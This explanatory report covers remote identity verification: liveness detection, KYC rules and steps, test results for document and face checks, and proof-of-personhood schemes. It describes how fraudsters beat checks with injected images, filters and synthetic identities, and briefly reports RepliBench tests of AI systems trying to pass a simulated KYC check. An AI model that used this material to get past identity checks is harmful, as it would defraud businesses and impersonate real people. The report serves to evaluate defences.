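Both rounds measured presentation attacks. Kimery (2026) reported in September, in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, that the department is now extending the Rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. It also plans harder datasets and intends to publish vendors' names with their results starting with the third Rally, according to Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

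### Gestures against a live face swap

A person using a live face swap can do whatever an active check asks, so Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology tested whether the gestures still help expose the swap. Six volunteers completed 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with injected face swaps of 24 other people. In each session the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. The researchers scored the video for signs of manipulation using a detector they had not trained on either of the two face-swap programs.

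The researchers report the results as AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the gestures. This means it ranked a genuine session as more suspicious than an attack about one time in eight before the gestures and about one time in eighty with them.

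A high AUC does not determine where to set the threshold. With thresholds chosen in advance, the complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8 percent) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1 percent).

Some of the improvement may come from the extra footage rather than the gestures. No single type of action came close to 0.988. Head movements reached 0.927 against one program and 0.943 against the other, and changes of expression made no clear difference. An average over five or more stretches of video is steadier than a score from two seconds, whatever the person is doing, and the study had no equally long recording of people holding still for comparison.

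Covering part of the face seems to have made one of the programs harder to detect. The AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.910 for holding still. The researchers had set that program to leave objects in front of the face visible, which may have removed the glitches the gesture was supposed to expose. Earlier work had found this kind of challenge effective, so vendors have to keep reviewing which gestures they use.

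Attackers were also slower. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds in attacks, depending on the program. Using timing to detect attacks gave an AUC of only 0.732 per session, and faster hardware would probably shrink the gap.

The study's error rates are very rough because its sample was small. Four rejections in 36 sessions fit a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent, before accounting for the sessions coming from only six people. All six were from one broad ethnic group, and the oldest was 51. The researchers also dropped sessions that timed out without counting them, and some of those may have been genuine people who couldn't finish. The result is decent evidence that random gestures are worth adding to passive analysis, but Maria's supplier couldn't count on the same rate from a product it buys.

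### Age checks that websites already use

Lavermicocca and colleagues, at the Polytechnic University of Milan, tested commercial services that are in use. They found fifteen companies that verify ages for adult websites in Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Ten of these companies estimate age from a selfie, and the researchers tried several kinds of false image against each of the ten, both in front of the camera and by injection. They counted a company as bypassed if an attack worked within three attempts.

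| Class of attack | Companies bypassed, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Presentation: a fake shown to a genuine camera | 5 |
| Injection on a simulated phone | 9 |
| Injection on a modified phone | 7 |
| At least one kind of injection | 10 |

Five companies stopped every presentation attack, but injection attacks fooled all five. A certificate for resisting presentation attacks would have been accurate for those companies, as far as these tests went, but it would not have helped anyone predict the injection failures.

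Deepfakes did no better than simple video filters of the kind people use on social media. The filters got past the checks of nine companies, deepfakes eight and still images four. Some defences partly worked. One company refused faces injected on a simulated phone, and two others, which flashed random colours at the face, resisted injection on a modified phone but not on a simulated one.

These figures count companies, so they aren't APCERs. A company counts as bypassed whether its check fails once in three attempts or every time, so "five out of ten" doesn't mean that half of all fakes get through. An age check is also easier to defeat than a bank's check, because any adult face will do. The study can't show how Maria's bank would fare, but it shows that paying a specialist company for a liveness check doesn't guarantee any protection against injection.

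How often criminals use injection is much less clear. Many of the companies best placed to count attacks also sell the protection. Identy.io, for example, calls injection the fast-growing threat in its press release but gives no figures. When vendors publish counts, the numbers depend on who their customers are and leave out any attacks their software missed.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the supplier buys a check with the best passive system's rates, an APCER of 1.7 percent and a BPCER of 0.5 percent. What a pass means still depends on how many attackers try it. If *a* is the share of attempts that are attacks, then

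share of passes that are attacks = *a* × APCER ÷ (*a* × APCER + (1 − *a*) × (1 − BPCER)).

The table shows what happens to 100,000 attempts when 1 percent and when 20 percent of them are attacks.

| | 1% attacks | 20% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks accepted | 17 | 340 |
| Genuine people accepted | 98,505 | 79,600 |
| Attacks rejected | 983 | 19,660 |
| Genuine people rejected | 495 | 400 |
| Share of passes that are attacks | 0.017% (1 in 5,800) | 0.43% (1 in 235) |

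The same liveness check can give very different results depending on how many of the attempts are attacks. Suppose attacks make up 1 percent of attempts at a shop that attracts few criminals, and 20 percent at a service that pays every new customer a bonus. The share of impostors among the people accepted would be about 25 times as high at the service. At the shop, a third of the people rejected would be genuine, compared with one in fifty at the service, so it would be a bad mistake for the shop to treat a failed check as proof of fraud.

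The 0.43 percent figure depends on having the best product. With an APCER of 14 percent, like that of the Rally's second-best passive system, more than 3 percent of passes would be attacks in the 20 percent case. If the attackers used injection and the check couldn't detect it at all, a fifth of the passes would be attacks, the same share the supplier would face without the check.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt comes from a different person, but an attacker can try again. If each try has a 1.7 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 succeeds is 1 − 0.983⁴⁰, or about 50 percent. At an APCER of 14 percent, five tries give an attacker a chance of just over 50 percent.

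Assuming that attempts are independent is convenient but unrealistic. An APCER of 1.7 percent could mean that every mask has a 1.7 percent chance on each try, or that one mask in sixty works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, trying the same bad mask 40 times will fail every time, but an attacker who finds the good one can use it repeatedly. Attackers also learn from failure, since a message such as "move to better light" can show them what to change, so later tries are more likely to succeed.

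The operator can reduce the attacker's chance of success by limiting attempts and by linking those that come from the same device or use the same face. A limit of three tries would cut that chance from about 50 percent to 5 percent, if the tries were independent and the attacker couldn't open another account. Lavermicocca and colleagues note that software can automate the attacks they tested, which makes repeated attempts easy, so a limit matters at least as much as a slightly lower APCER.

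### Who gets turned away

Error rates for genuine people differ most clearly by age. In the 2024 test, active systems failed 9 percent of the time for people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of the time for people aged 46 and over, Biometric Update reports. When the department looked at each of the six active systems on both iPhones and Android phones, older people had significantly higher rejection rates in ten of the twelve combinations. Some active systems still had higher error rates for older users in the Rally, according to Paravision, which competed with a passive system.

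Differences by gender, race and skin tone were less consistent. The 2024 test found no regular pattern among the active systems, and only one or two of the fifteen passive systems showed a significant difference for any given group. But a test with about 660 volunteers can detect only fairly large differences. If 100 of them had dark skin and a system wrongly rejected 3 percent of people, it would reject about three of the 100, and chance could easily make that one or six. The test would probably miss a real difference between a 3 percent rejection rate for one group and 5 percent for another, which at a bank with a million customers would mean thousands of additional wrongful rejections.

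Vendors' statements about fairness need careful reading. Idemia announced that in 2024 its system had caught every attack in each gender, race and skin-tone group, but this doesn't show whether the system rejected genuine people at equal rates across those groups.

Part of the age gap may come from difficulty using the phone rather than from the face itself. Active systems require people to hold the device correctly and follow instructions within a time limit, which is harder for someone with poor eyesight, a tremor or a stiff neck. The passive systems in these tests used pictures the department had already taken, so the error rates don't reflect any trouble people would have had taking a usable selfie at home. Passive checks may therefore look fairer in these tests than they are in use. Rejection rates also varied by type of phone, with Identy.io's system rejecting 3.4 percent of genuine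 people on Android and 6 percent on iPhones.

Retrying a face scan mostly helps people who failed by chance. If a 50-year-old Maria had a 20 percent chance of failing each time and the tries were independent, she would fail three in a row less than 1 percent of the time. But if she failed because of her old phone or shaking hand, the same problem will affect her second and third tries. The supplier needs another way to verify customers who keep failing, such as calling Maria on a number it already trusts. That method must be about as hard to fool as the face scan, because an attacker can fail the scan on purpose to reach it.

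## What does a KYC check establish about who controls an account?

A liveness check can show that a living person is in front of the camera, but it can't reveal her name to the supplier. The law requires banks to find out their customers' names. If 18,000 euros arrives from an account held by Maria's firm, the supplier can infer that a bank once checked who was behind the firm. How much the supplier can conclude from that about today's payment depends on what the bank checked and what has happened to the account since.

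### What the law requires

Lawmakers wrote KYC rules mainly to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, not to reassure people who trade with a bank's customers. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* generally requires a bank to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an individual's account. The bank must then verify enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

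The rule allows a bank to verify a customer without a passport check or face scan, by comparing the customer's details with a credit agency's records. The bank may do this within a reasonable time after opening the account. A supplier told that an American customer has "passed KYC" therefore can't conclude that anybody compared a face with a photo. FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crime unit) and other regulators stress in their guidance that identification is "only one part" of a bank's duties against money laundering.

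The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation goes further. It takes effect on 10 July 2027, according to *AMLA to Submit Final EU Due Diligence Rules by 10 July* (Rizwan, 2026). A bank will have to verify a customer's identity with an identity document or a sufficiently secure electronic ID, normally before the relationship begins. It will also have to find out who ultimately owns a company, what the customer wants the account for, and whether anyone acting for the customer is authorised to do so.

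The bank's duty to check a representative's authority is close to what the supplier wants to know, but it applies only to people. The bank has to record the representative's date of birth and nationality, which an AI agent doesn't have. The bank will probably treat Maria's agent as a tool she uses, like accounting software, and identify only Maria.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards behind such laws. Its guidance on digital identity made remote checks easier to justify. According to a summary by the Financial Stability Board (2020), opening an account without meeting the customer can count as standard or even lower risk if the bank uses a reliable and independent digital ID system with suitable safeguards.

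### The steps of a remote check

A bank that opens accounts through an app typically works in this order:

1. The customer enters her details, such as her name, date of birth and address.
2. She photographs her passport or identity card. Software examines the layout and security features, compares the printed details with the machine-readable lines, and looks for signs that the camera is filming a copy or a screen. The bank may also compare the details with official records.
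3. She takes a selfie. The software tests it for liveness and compares her face with the photo on the document.
4. The bank looks for her name on sanctions lists and lists of suspected terrorists.
5. Once the account is open, the bank monitors its payments and updates its records from time to time.

Everything except the monitoring can be over within minutes.

Some banks also have the customer hold her phone against the chip in her passport. The phone reads the chip's data, and software verifies the issuing country's digital signature. This is much stronger evidence than a photo of the document, because a forger who can print a convincing passport can't produce the signature without the country's private key. The check doesn't help against a stolen passport, because its chip is genuine.

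### Three levels of assurance

"Verified" can refer to very different amounts of checking, so NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three identity assurance levels (IALs). NIST wrote them for US government services, so they don't bind Maria's bank, but they are unusually precise about what each level involves.

NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. An employee card can be fair evidence, while a passport counts as superior if the service verifies the signature on its chip.

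| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Online or in person | Online or in person | In person, or at a supervised kiosk with staff on video |
| Evidence | One item, fair or better | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Same as IAL2 |
| Ways to link the applicant to the evidence | Code sent to a confirmed address, login to a related account, or face comparison | Posted code, login to a related account or digital ID, or face comparison | Face or other biometric comparison |
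| Provider keeps a biometric sample | Not required | Not required | Required |

A person can reach IAL2 without showing her face. She might submit images of two documents and then type in codes that the provider posts to her address. NIST accepts this because intercepting letters is slow and hard to do on a large scale, but warns that relatives and close associates can still do it. Maria's warehouse manager, who opens the firm's post, would be well placed to do so. The provider has to record which method it used and tell the services that rely on the result.

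If somebody later asks to recover Maria's account, the provider can use the biometric sample collected at IAL3 to check whether that person is the woman who enrolled. Without a sample or a photo on file, it can only ask for documents again.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* also set limits on errors in automated checks.

| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accepting a false document | 10% |
| Rejecting a genuine document | 10% |
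| Matching the wrong person's face | 0.01% |
| Failing to match the right person's face | 1% |
| Accepting an impersonator who shows the camera a fake | Under 7% |

There is no such limit for injected images. Providers must instead look for software that imitates a camera, simulated phones and phones with disabled security features. They must analyse every image and video for signs of forgery, measure how often their software misses known fakes, and disclose that rate to client services on request. On a live video call, staff must make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of her face, though results from Firc and colleagues suggest that this request can backfire. NIST concedes that liveness checks and live capture of documents don't stop every injection attack.

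Providers also take time to adopt new rules. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, told its partners in a notice titled *New ID type* that it was still operating under its certification for the previous version of the guidelines.

### How well software recognises false documents

The Department of Homeland Security's Rally, which tested liveness products, also tested seven systems that check photos of identity documents. The results came out in February 2026. According to Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, the department used more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 US states and Washington, DC, and thousands of fakes. It rated a system as performing well if each of its error rates was below 10 percent, which is also NIST's limit for documents.

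Five of the seven ID document validation systems accepted too many fakes, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only Microblink's system stayed within the limits for both types of error.

| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
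| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| An unnamed vendor's | Over 10% | Over 97% |

Incode's system rejected fewer than one in 160 genuine documents, which would suit a bank that mainly wants to avoid inconveniencing its customers, but it also accepted about one in seven fakes.

The unnamed system accepted a larger share of the fake documents than of the genuine ones, so its high rejection rate was not a sign of strict security. If 1 percent of the documents a bank received were fake, more than 3 percent of those this system accepted would be fake, and the bank would be more likely to get a genuine document by picking one at random.

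The rates may not apply to Maria's passport. All the genuine documents were American, and the sources disagree about the sample, with Biometric Update mentioning only Maryland and California. The test also covered only photos of documents, so it did not measure how well banks verify chips.

### How well software matches faces

Matching a selfie to the photo on a document went much better. The department tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all its thresholds, and five met its stricter goals. But three systems failed to match more than half of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some had trouble because they couldn't properly crop the photo out of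 the document before comparing faces.

The best systems very rarely made false matches. Paravision reported 26 in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about one in 300,000. Such a low rate can make a system look better than it is if many of the pairs look nothing alike, such as a young man and an old woman. A thief with several stolen passports will choose the one whose photo looks most like him.

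The department therefore also compared people from similar demographic groups. The median system made about 11 times as many false matches on these pairs as on random ones, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates. Shufti, one of the five vendors that met the main goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts, or one in 5,000, which is still low. But people in the same demographic group don't necessarily look alike, so a thief choosing from hundreds of passports could probably do better than the impostors in this test.

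### Ways around the check

Fraudsters get through KYC in several ways, and each is a problem for a different step.

| What the fraudster uses | Step that has to catch it |
|---|---|
| A forged document with his own photo | Document check |
| A stolen document whose photo resembles him | Face match |
| A stolen document and a fake of its owner's face | Liveness and injection checks |
| A synthetic identity | Comparison with official records |
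| A company whose real owner is hidden | Questions about ownership |

If a forger puts his own photo on an identity document and takes a real selfie, even excellent liveness and face-matching software only confirms that he is a live person who matches the photo. The FIDO Alliance distinguishes counterfeits, made outside the issuing authority, from genuine documents that someone has altered. Altered documents can be harder to catch because most of their security features are real.

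A person whose identity is used to open an account may find out. NIST requires providers to send a notice to the applicant's confirmed address after every successful identity check and to explain how to dispute the check. The notice would alert the victim unless the thief had also registered his own address.

A synthetic identity combines real data with invented data, such as a genuine identification number with a made-up name. Criminals use such identities to open accounts and evade detection, according to the summary of a FATF study in Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026). Synthetic identities can be harder to discover than stolen ones because the person in the bank's file doesn't exist and so can't report the fraud. NIST requires providers to compare details with authoritative or credible records and to check that the applicant isn't registered as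 dead. It also recommends checking how long the applicant's phone or email account has existed, since an invented person often has a short history. A living human may well be behind a synthetic customer's account, but the name on it won't help a supplier find that person to sue them.

A bank's file on a company can name a real person who doesn't control it. The bank may correctly verify, from genuine documents, that the company exists and that its director is who she says she is, while someone else gives her instructions. The EU regulation requires such nominee directors to tell the company whom they act for, and requires the company to pass this on to the bank and a central register. Banks must report most discrepancies within 14 days of finding them. These rules make hiding an owner riskier, but they depend heavily on disclosure by the people hiding the owner. If a bank has tried every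 possible means and still can't identify an owner, it must record that and identify the senior managers instead.

A genuine customer has to pass every step of a KYC check, while a fraudster has to beat only the steps that block his method. Suppose a bank combined Microblink's document check, which rejected 3.15 percent of genuine documents, with Paravision's liveness check, which rejected 0.5 percent of genuine people, and a face match that failed for 1 percent of genuine customers. If the errors were independent, about 95.4 percent of genuine customers would pass (0.9685 × 0.995 × 0.99). Nearly one in twenty would fail, even though two of the three components were among the best the department tested.

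Software might also try to pass KYC without human help. Every AI system tested in *RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute's 2025 set of tests, failed a simple simulated KYC check, but the institute expected this to change as image generation improved. Models have since become far more capable, so the result is no evidence that a current system would fail.

### Maria's account a year later

Suppose none of this went wrong. Maria opened the firm's account last year with her own passport, the bank verified the chip, her face matched and the ownership records were correct. Today 18,000 euros goes from the account to the supplier. Maria may have made the payment on her phone, or it may have come from her agent using her login, a former employee whose access she forgot to cancel, or someone who pays her to use the account. The passport scan, selfie and ownership records in the bank's file are the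 same in every case, so they don't show who made the payment.

The passport check linked Maria to the account on the day she opened it, but only the login links her to today's payment. Anyone who obtains the login, with or without her permission, can act under the identity that the check verified. For the supplier, a KYC check is therefore decent evidence of Maria's identity when she opened the account, and of her presence then if it included a liveness check. It isn't evidence that she authorised an agent, approved this payment or could stop the next one.

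The law doesn't routinely require a bank to repeat the check when the account's operator changes. The US identification rule defines a customer as someone who opens a new account, and BankersOnline's copy of the definition excludes existing account holders whose identity the bank reasonably believes it knows. Giving an agent a password doesn't open a new account. The EU regulation requires fresh checks when a bank doubts that it is dealing with the customer or someone authorised to act for her. But if the agent uses Maria's login and behaves much as she did, the bank has no reason to doubt that.

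The supplier's evidence is also second-hand, because the supplier can't see the bank's file and doesn't know how thorough the check was. The US rule lets one bank rely on another's identification only if the other is a regulated institution and certifies every year, under a contract, that it is doing the checks. The supplier has no such arrangement with Maria's bank. It does get a better chance of recourse. If the deal turns out to be fraud, the police can ask the bank for a name and address, which is more than they could get from an email account.

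### What monitoring adds

Monitoring is the only part of KYC that concerns what happens to the account later. Under the EU regulation, banks have to compare payments with what they know about the customer and her business and, where necessary, with the origin and destination of the money. They also have to update customer information at least every five years, or every year for higher-risk customers, and sooner if relevant circumstances change. Five years is much longer than Maria's one-year contract, and an update needn't involve another face scan. In *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on Customer Due Diligence* (2026), the European Banking Federation asks regulators to avoid "unnecessary re-verification" of customers whom a bank has already properly identified.

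The comparison of payments can catch a thief who empties the account or sends money to a country where Maria has never done business. But it works by detecting change, and handing work to an agent changes a lot. Suppose Maria used to make ten payments a month from her own phone, during office hours, to the same few suppliers. Her new agent runs on a rented server, compares dozens of suppliers and pays a new one 18,000 euros at two in the morning. Someone who had stolen her login could produce the same pattern.

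A legitimate agent could trigger several of the signals NIST recommends for detecting fraud during identity checks, including unusual internet addresses and locations, unfamiliar devices and bursts of activity. NIST also requires defences against bots during enrolment, so an agent that tried to fill in Maria's application might be blocked. A bank that uses similar signals to monitor payments could stop the 18,000 euros from reaching the supplier, even though Maria wanted the payment to go through.

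Monitoring can also miss real fraud. A patient fraudster who pays plausible amounts during office hours looks like Maria. And if the bank loosens its rules to stop false alarms about an agent that pays new suppliers at night, it is less likely to notice a thief who does the same.

An alert is most useful when it leads the bank to ask Maria. If she confirms the payment over a channel her agent can't use, the bank has fresh evidence of her identity and approval. She can prevent some false alarms by telling the bank about the agent beforehand and using a separate login for it if the bank offers one. The bank can then judge the agent's payments against the agent's own history and still treat a two o'clock payment from Maria's phone as suspicious.

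## What do proof-of-personhood schemes prove?

A KYC check gives a bank a customer's name, but many services only want to stop one person from posing as many. Suppose Maria's supplier sends every new customer a free box of samples. An agent could open a thousand accounts overnight and order a thousand boxes. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many identities that look independent. A proof-of-personhood scheme limits the damage by giving each person a single credential with no name on it. The supplier could then send one box per credential.

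The hard part of a proof-of-personhood scheme is deciding who gets a credential. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a result by the computer scientist John Douceur that nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Some schemes rely on such an authority, while others use networks of acquaintances or public gatherings instead and usually provide weaker guarantees.

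### The 2024 proposal

Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials because AI was making fake accounts harder to recognise and reducing the human labour needed to run convincing ones. The proposal relies on the fact that AI in 2024 couldn't turn up somewhere in person or forge good cryptography. Enrolment therefore depends on something that happened offline, such as a visit to a passport office, and cryptography protects the credential afterwards.

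The paper sets two requirements. To uphold the limit of one credential per person, an issuer must either let credentials expire or regularly check that the original holder still has them. The credential must also keep its holder's activity private. The holder has a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody can use the credential to connect the pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

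The limit applies to each issuer separately. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts, though five fake accounts do much less harm than five thousand. Adler and colleagues prefer multiple issuers to a single issuer for everybody, which could dictate terms to its users.

They expect three benefits: fewer invented people on social media, bans that offenders can't escape by opening a new account, and AI agents that can show that a real person stands behind them. The third is closest to what Maria's supplier wants, but they concede that someone harmed by an agent can sue its principal only if the principal is identifiable, and a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anyone. This limitation matters far more for a one-year contract than for a box of samples.

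Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, the largest proof-of-personhood project. The paper thanks an employee of World's developer for contributing ideas, but says it endorses no particular scheme.

### Counting people without naming them

A site doesn't need to know who Maria is to recognise that she has come back. The usual method starts at enrolment, when her phone generates a long random secret, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key. Once the issuer is satisfied that she is a person who hasn't enrolled before, it adds the public key to a list.

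When she visits a site, the phone feeds the secret and the site's name into a hash function:

pseudonym = H(secret, site name)

Cryptographers call the result a nullifier. The same inputs always give the same output, so the supplier's site receives the same pseudonym every time and can refuse to send a second box. Another site has a different name, so it receives a different pseudonym, and neither site can recover the secret or tell that the two pseudonyms came from it. This protection depends on the secret being random. If the phone used Maria's tax number instead, anyone with a list of tax numbers could hash each one with the site's name until a result matched her pseudonym.

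Nothing described so far stops software from making up a string and calling it a pseudonym. The phone therefore also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is roughly "I know a secret whose public key is on the issuer's list, and this pseudonym is the hash of that secret and this site's name." The part about the list keeps out anyone who hasn't enrolled, and the part about the hash stops Maria from inventing a new pseudonym every day.

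A simpler case, with a single known public key, shows how someone can prove she knows a secret without revealing it. Let *x* be the secret, *g* a public number and *y* = *g*ˣ the public key. The arithmetic is modular, wrapping around like a clock, and nobody can feasibly work back from *y* to *x*.

1. Maria's phone picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*ʳ.
2. The site replies with a random number *c*.
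3. The phone sends *s* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The site checks that *g*ˢ = *t* × *y*ᶜ.

The check succeeds for anyone who knows *x*, because *g* to the power *r* + *cx* equals *g*ʳ × (*g*ˣ)ᶜ. Someone who doesn't know *x* could pass by guessing *c* beforehand and choosing *t* to fit, but *c* has far too many possible values to guess. The site learns nothing useful about *x* from *s*, because the unknown *r* hides it. Proof of personhood needs more elaborate mathematics, since the site mustn't learn *y* either, only that it is on the list.

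The credential's privacy protections don't cover other information that could identify its holder. Sites can often recognise a returning visitor by her browser, as Adler and colleagues point out, or by her network address. If Maria has to give a delivery address for her samples, the supplier will know where she works anyway.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) sets formal security goals for such schemes, including resistance to Sybil attacks and unlinkability across contexts. It describes an "ideal functionality", which is what a perfectly trustworthy middleman would do, and constructs protocols meant to achieve the same thing without the middleman.

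The framework combines personhood credentials with relationship credentials, which people issue to each other. A personhood credential supports the claim that Maria is one real person, while relationship credentials from three earlier suppliers could show that she has done real business before. Her new supplier would probably learn more from those than from proof of personhood alone. But the framework relies on trusted authorities to attest that each person is unique, and cryptography can't check whether an authority scanned the same person twice.

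### What a valid proof leaves open

These proofs depend on a secret number stored on a phone. Like a signature, a valid proof shows only that someone or something had the secret, so if Maria's agent can use it, the agent can produce valid proofs while she sleeps. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly says that the guarantees of World's credential and others like it hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials and software can't generate them.

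A fresh face check makes the proof evidence of presence as well as uniqueness. According to *BioBind* (2026), World's Face Auth feature runs the check on the user's phone. Draft specifications would instead run it in a sealed area of a cloud server, which would receive the raw images and sign the result. The phone would then tie that result to the credential and to the site's specific request. Running the check on the phone keeps Maria's face images off World's servers, but an attacker may be able to inject false images on a phone he controls. A cloud check is harder to tamper with, but Maria has to trust the people who run it.

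### Four ways to enrol people only once

The cryptography is much the same whoever the issuer is. The schemes differ mainly in how they stop someone from enrolling twice.

| Family | What limits people to one credential | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Nobody has a second pair of eyes | The system mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled |
| Government identity | The state issues one identity per person | People without papers can't enrol |
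| Vouching | Acquaintances confirm that a person is real | One person collects vouches in two separate circles |
| Simultaneous events | Nobody can be in two places at once | Few people keep turning up, and online tests may admit software |

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the main biometric scheme. People look into the Orb, a device that photographs their irises. Software unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, applies filters that respond to texture at different sizes and angles, and records the result as a string of bits called an iris code. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from World's white paper, explains that two random codes differ in about half their bits, whereas two pictures of the same eye differ in far fewer. If a newcomer's code is close enough to a stored one, the system treats her as already enrolled. World first used the scheme to hand out its digital token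 once per person, which is the same problem as the supplier's samples.

World says it has verified about 18 million people, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), up from the 6 million it announced in July 2024. World's white paper concludes that only biometrics can meet all its requirements for a global scheme. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its rivals have stayed very small. Adler and colleagues put Proof of Humanity at roughly 17,000 members in 2022 and Idena at several thousand.

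Governments could reach more people without scanning their eyes. Every EU member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet, holding identification data that must be unique within that state. Porcelli proposes that a person's wallet show this data to one registered issuer, which gives her a limited stock of anonymous tokens. The issuer uses blind signatures, which let it sign the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later. Her browser spends one token at each site. If the wallet showed its data to every site directly, sites could use it to link her visits, and EU rules would require each site to register.

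These tokens are more private than a pseudonym, because a site can't tell whether two visits come from the same person, but for the same reason it can't ban anyone. Porcelli would prefer a zero-knowledge proof made by the wallet itself, with a pseudonym for each site, but nobody can deploy that yet. The limit on tokens also can't be enforced until wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer. And since the data only has to be unique within one state, someone with identity documents from two states could presumably enrol twice.

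Vouching networks try to use people's connections instead of scanners or passports. BrightID analyses who is connected to whom. A fraudster's fake accounts can vouch for each other freely, but he has to persuade real people to vouch for them, so the fakes should form a cluster with few links to everyone else. This assumes that honest users are well connected, and attacks at the edge of the network can defeat some of these methods. Duniter, a system for running cryptocurrencies, has a stricter version in which existing members certify newcomers under fixed rules and time limits.

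Proof of Humanity requires a photo, a video statement and a vouch from an existing member. Anyone can then challenge the entry. *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) notes that this process depends on members staying vigilant, and that undetected duplicates become more likely as the register grows. A video statement is much weaker evidence now that people do little better than chance at spotting fake video.

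A vouching network may not limit each person to one credential, even when everyone in it is honest. Maria's colleagues could truthfully vouch for her under one account and her cycling club under another, which would give her two credentials.

A pseudonym party relies instead on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Everyone who wants a credential attends a gathering at the same time, in as many places as necessary, and each person receives one credential. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes two currencies, PopCoin and Encointer, that enrol their users this way. Nobody has to show a passport or provide a biometric, but the organisers have to be honest, and anyone who is ill, working or looking after children has to wait for the next round.

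Idena moved the idea online with tests that everybody takes at the same time. This loses much of what made the gatherings work, because software can take many tests at once. Uniqueness then depends on the tests being too hard for software, and such tests rarely stay that hard for long. Some participants also rented out their keys, which can happen in any of these schemes.

### The odds of being mistaken for someone else

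A biometric scheme has to compare every newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so even a tiny error rate adds up. Let *p* be the false match rate, the chance that a comparison between two different people wrongly counts as a match, and *N* the number of people enrolled. If the comparisons are independent,

chance that a newcomer is wrongly rejected = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly *Np* when that is small.

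With 18 million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a billion, a newcomer has about a 1.8 percent chance of being wrongly rejected as already enrolled. The chance was lower when the database was smaller, so the system would have wrongly rejected about 160,000 people in total by the time it reached 18 million. With a billion people enrolled and the same false match rate, it would wrongly reject 63 percent of newcomers.

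World's white paper gives false match rates for a single eye in three reference systems, rather than using one in a billion. It says World's own algorithm performed about as well as the one reported by John Daugman, who developed the iris code. A newcomer's chance of being wrongly rejected depends on these rates and on whether a match on either eye is enough for rejection or both eyes have to match. The table applies the rates to 18 million people, assuming that errors on the two eyes are independent.

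| Reference system | False match rate, one eye | Newcomers rejected if either eye is enough | Newcomers rejected if both must match | Repeat enrolments missed if both must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's cautious early estimate | 1 in 1 million | Nearly all | 1 in 56,000 | 1% |
| Daugman's | 1 in 9 million | 98% | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.03% |
| NEC's | 1 in 100 million | 30% | 1 in 560 million | 8.8% |

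The white paper concludes that World must require a match on both eyes. At Daugman's rates, this requirement would make wrongful rejections about 80,000 times rarer than the 1.8 percent figure.

That improvement depends almost entirely on the two eyes being independent. Drooping eyelids, for example, cover part of both irises, which leaves fewer bits to compare and makes chance matches more likely in both eyes. If just one in a hundred false matches on one eye came with a false match on the other, the combined rate would be about one in a billion, and 2 percent of newcomers would fail. The white paper's figures are projections from single-eye rates, not counts of people whom Orbs have turned away, so they don't show whether false matches in the two eyes are independent.

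An operator can make the comparison stricter as the database grows. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* gives the odds of a false match at different thresholds, where the threshold is the largest share of differing bits that still counts as a match. The odds are 1 in 4 million at 0.33, 1 in 1.5 billion at 0.30, and 1 in 13 billion at 0.29. With 18 million people enrolled, moving from 0.33 to 0.29 would cut the wrongful rejection rate from 99 percent to 0.14 percent. But a stricter threshold also misses more people who are enrolling twice.

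There is good evidence that irises can support very low false match rates. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) compared 632,500 images from a border-control programme and found a false match rate below 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. At that rate, a scheme with a database of 18 million would wrongly reject fewer than one newcomer in 11,000. But a scanner in a shopping centre may produce worse images than those from border control.

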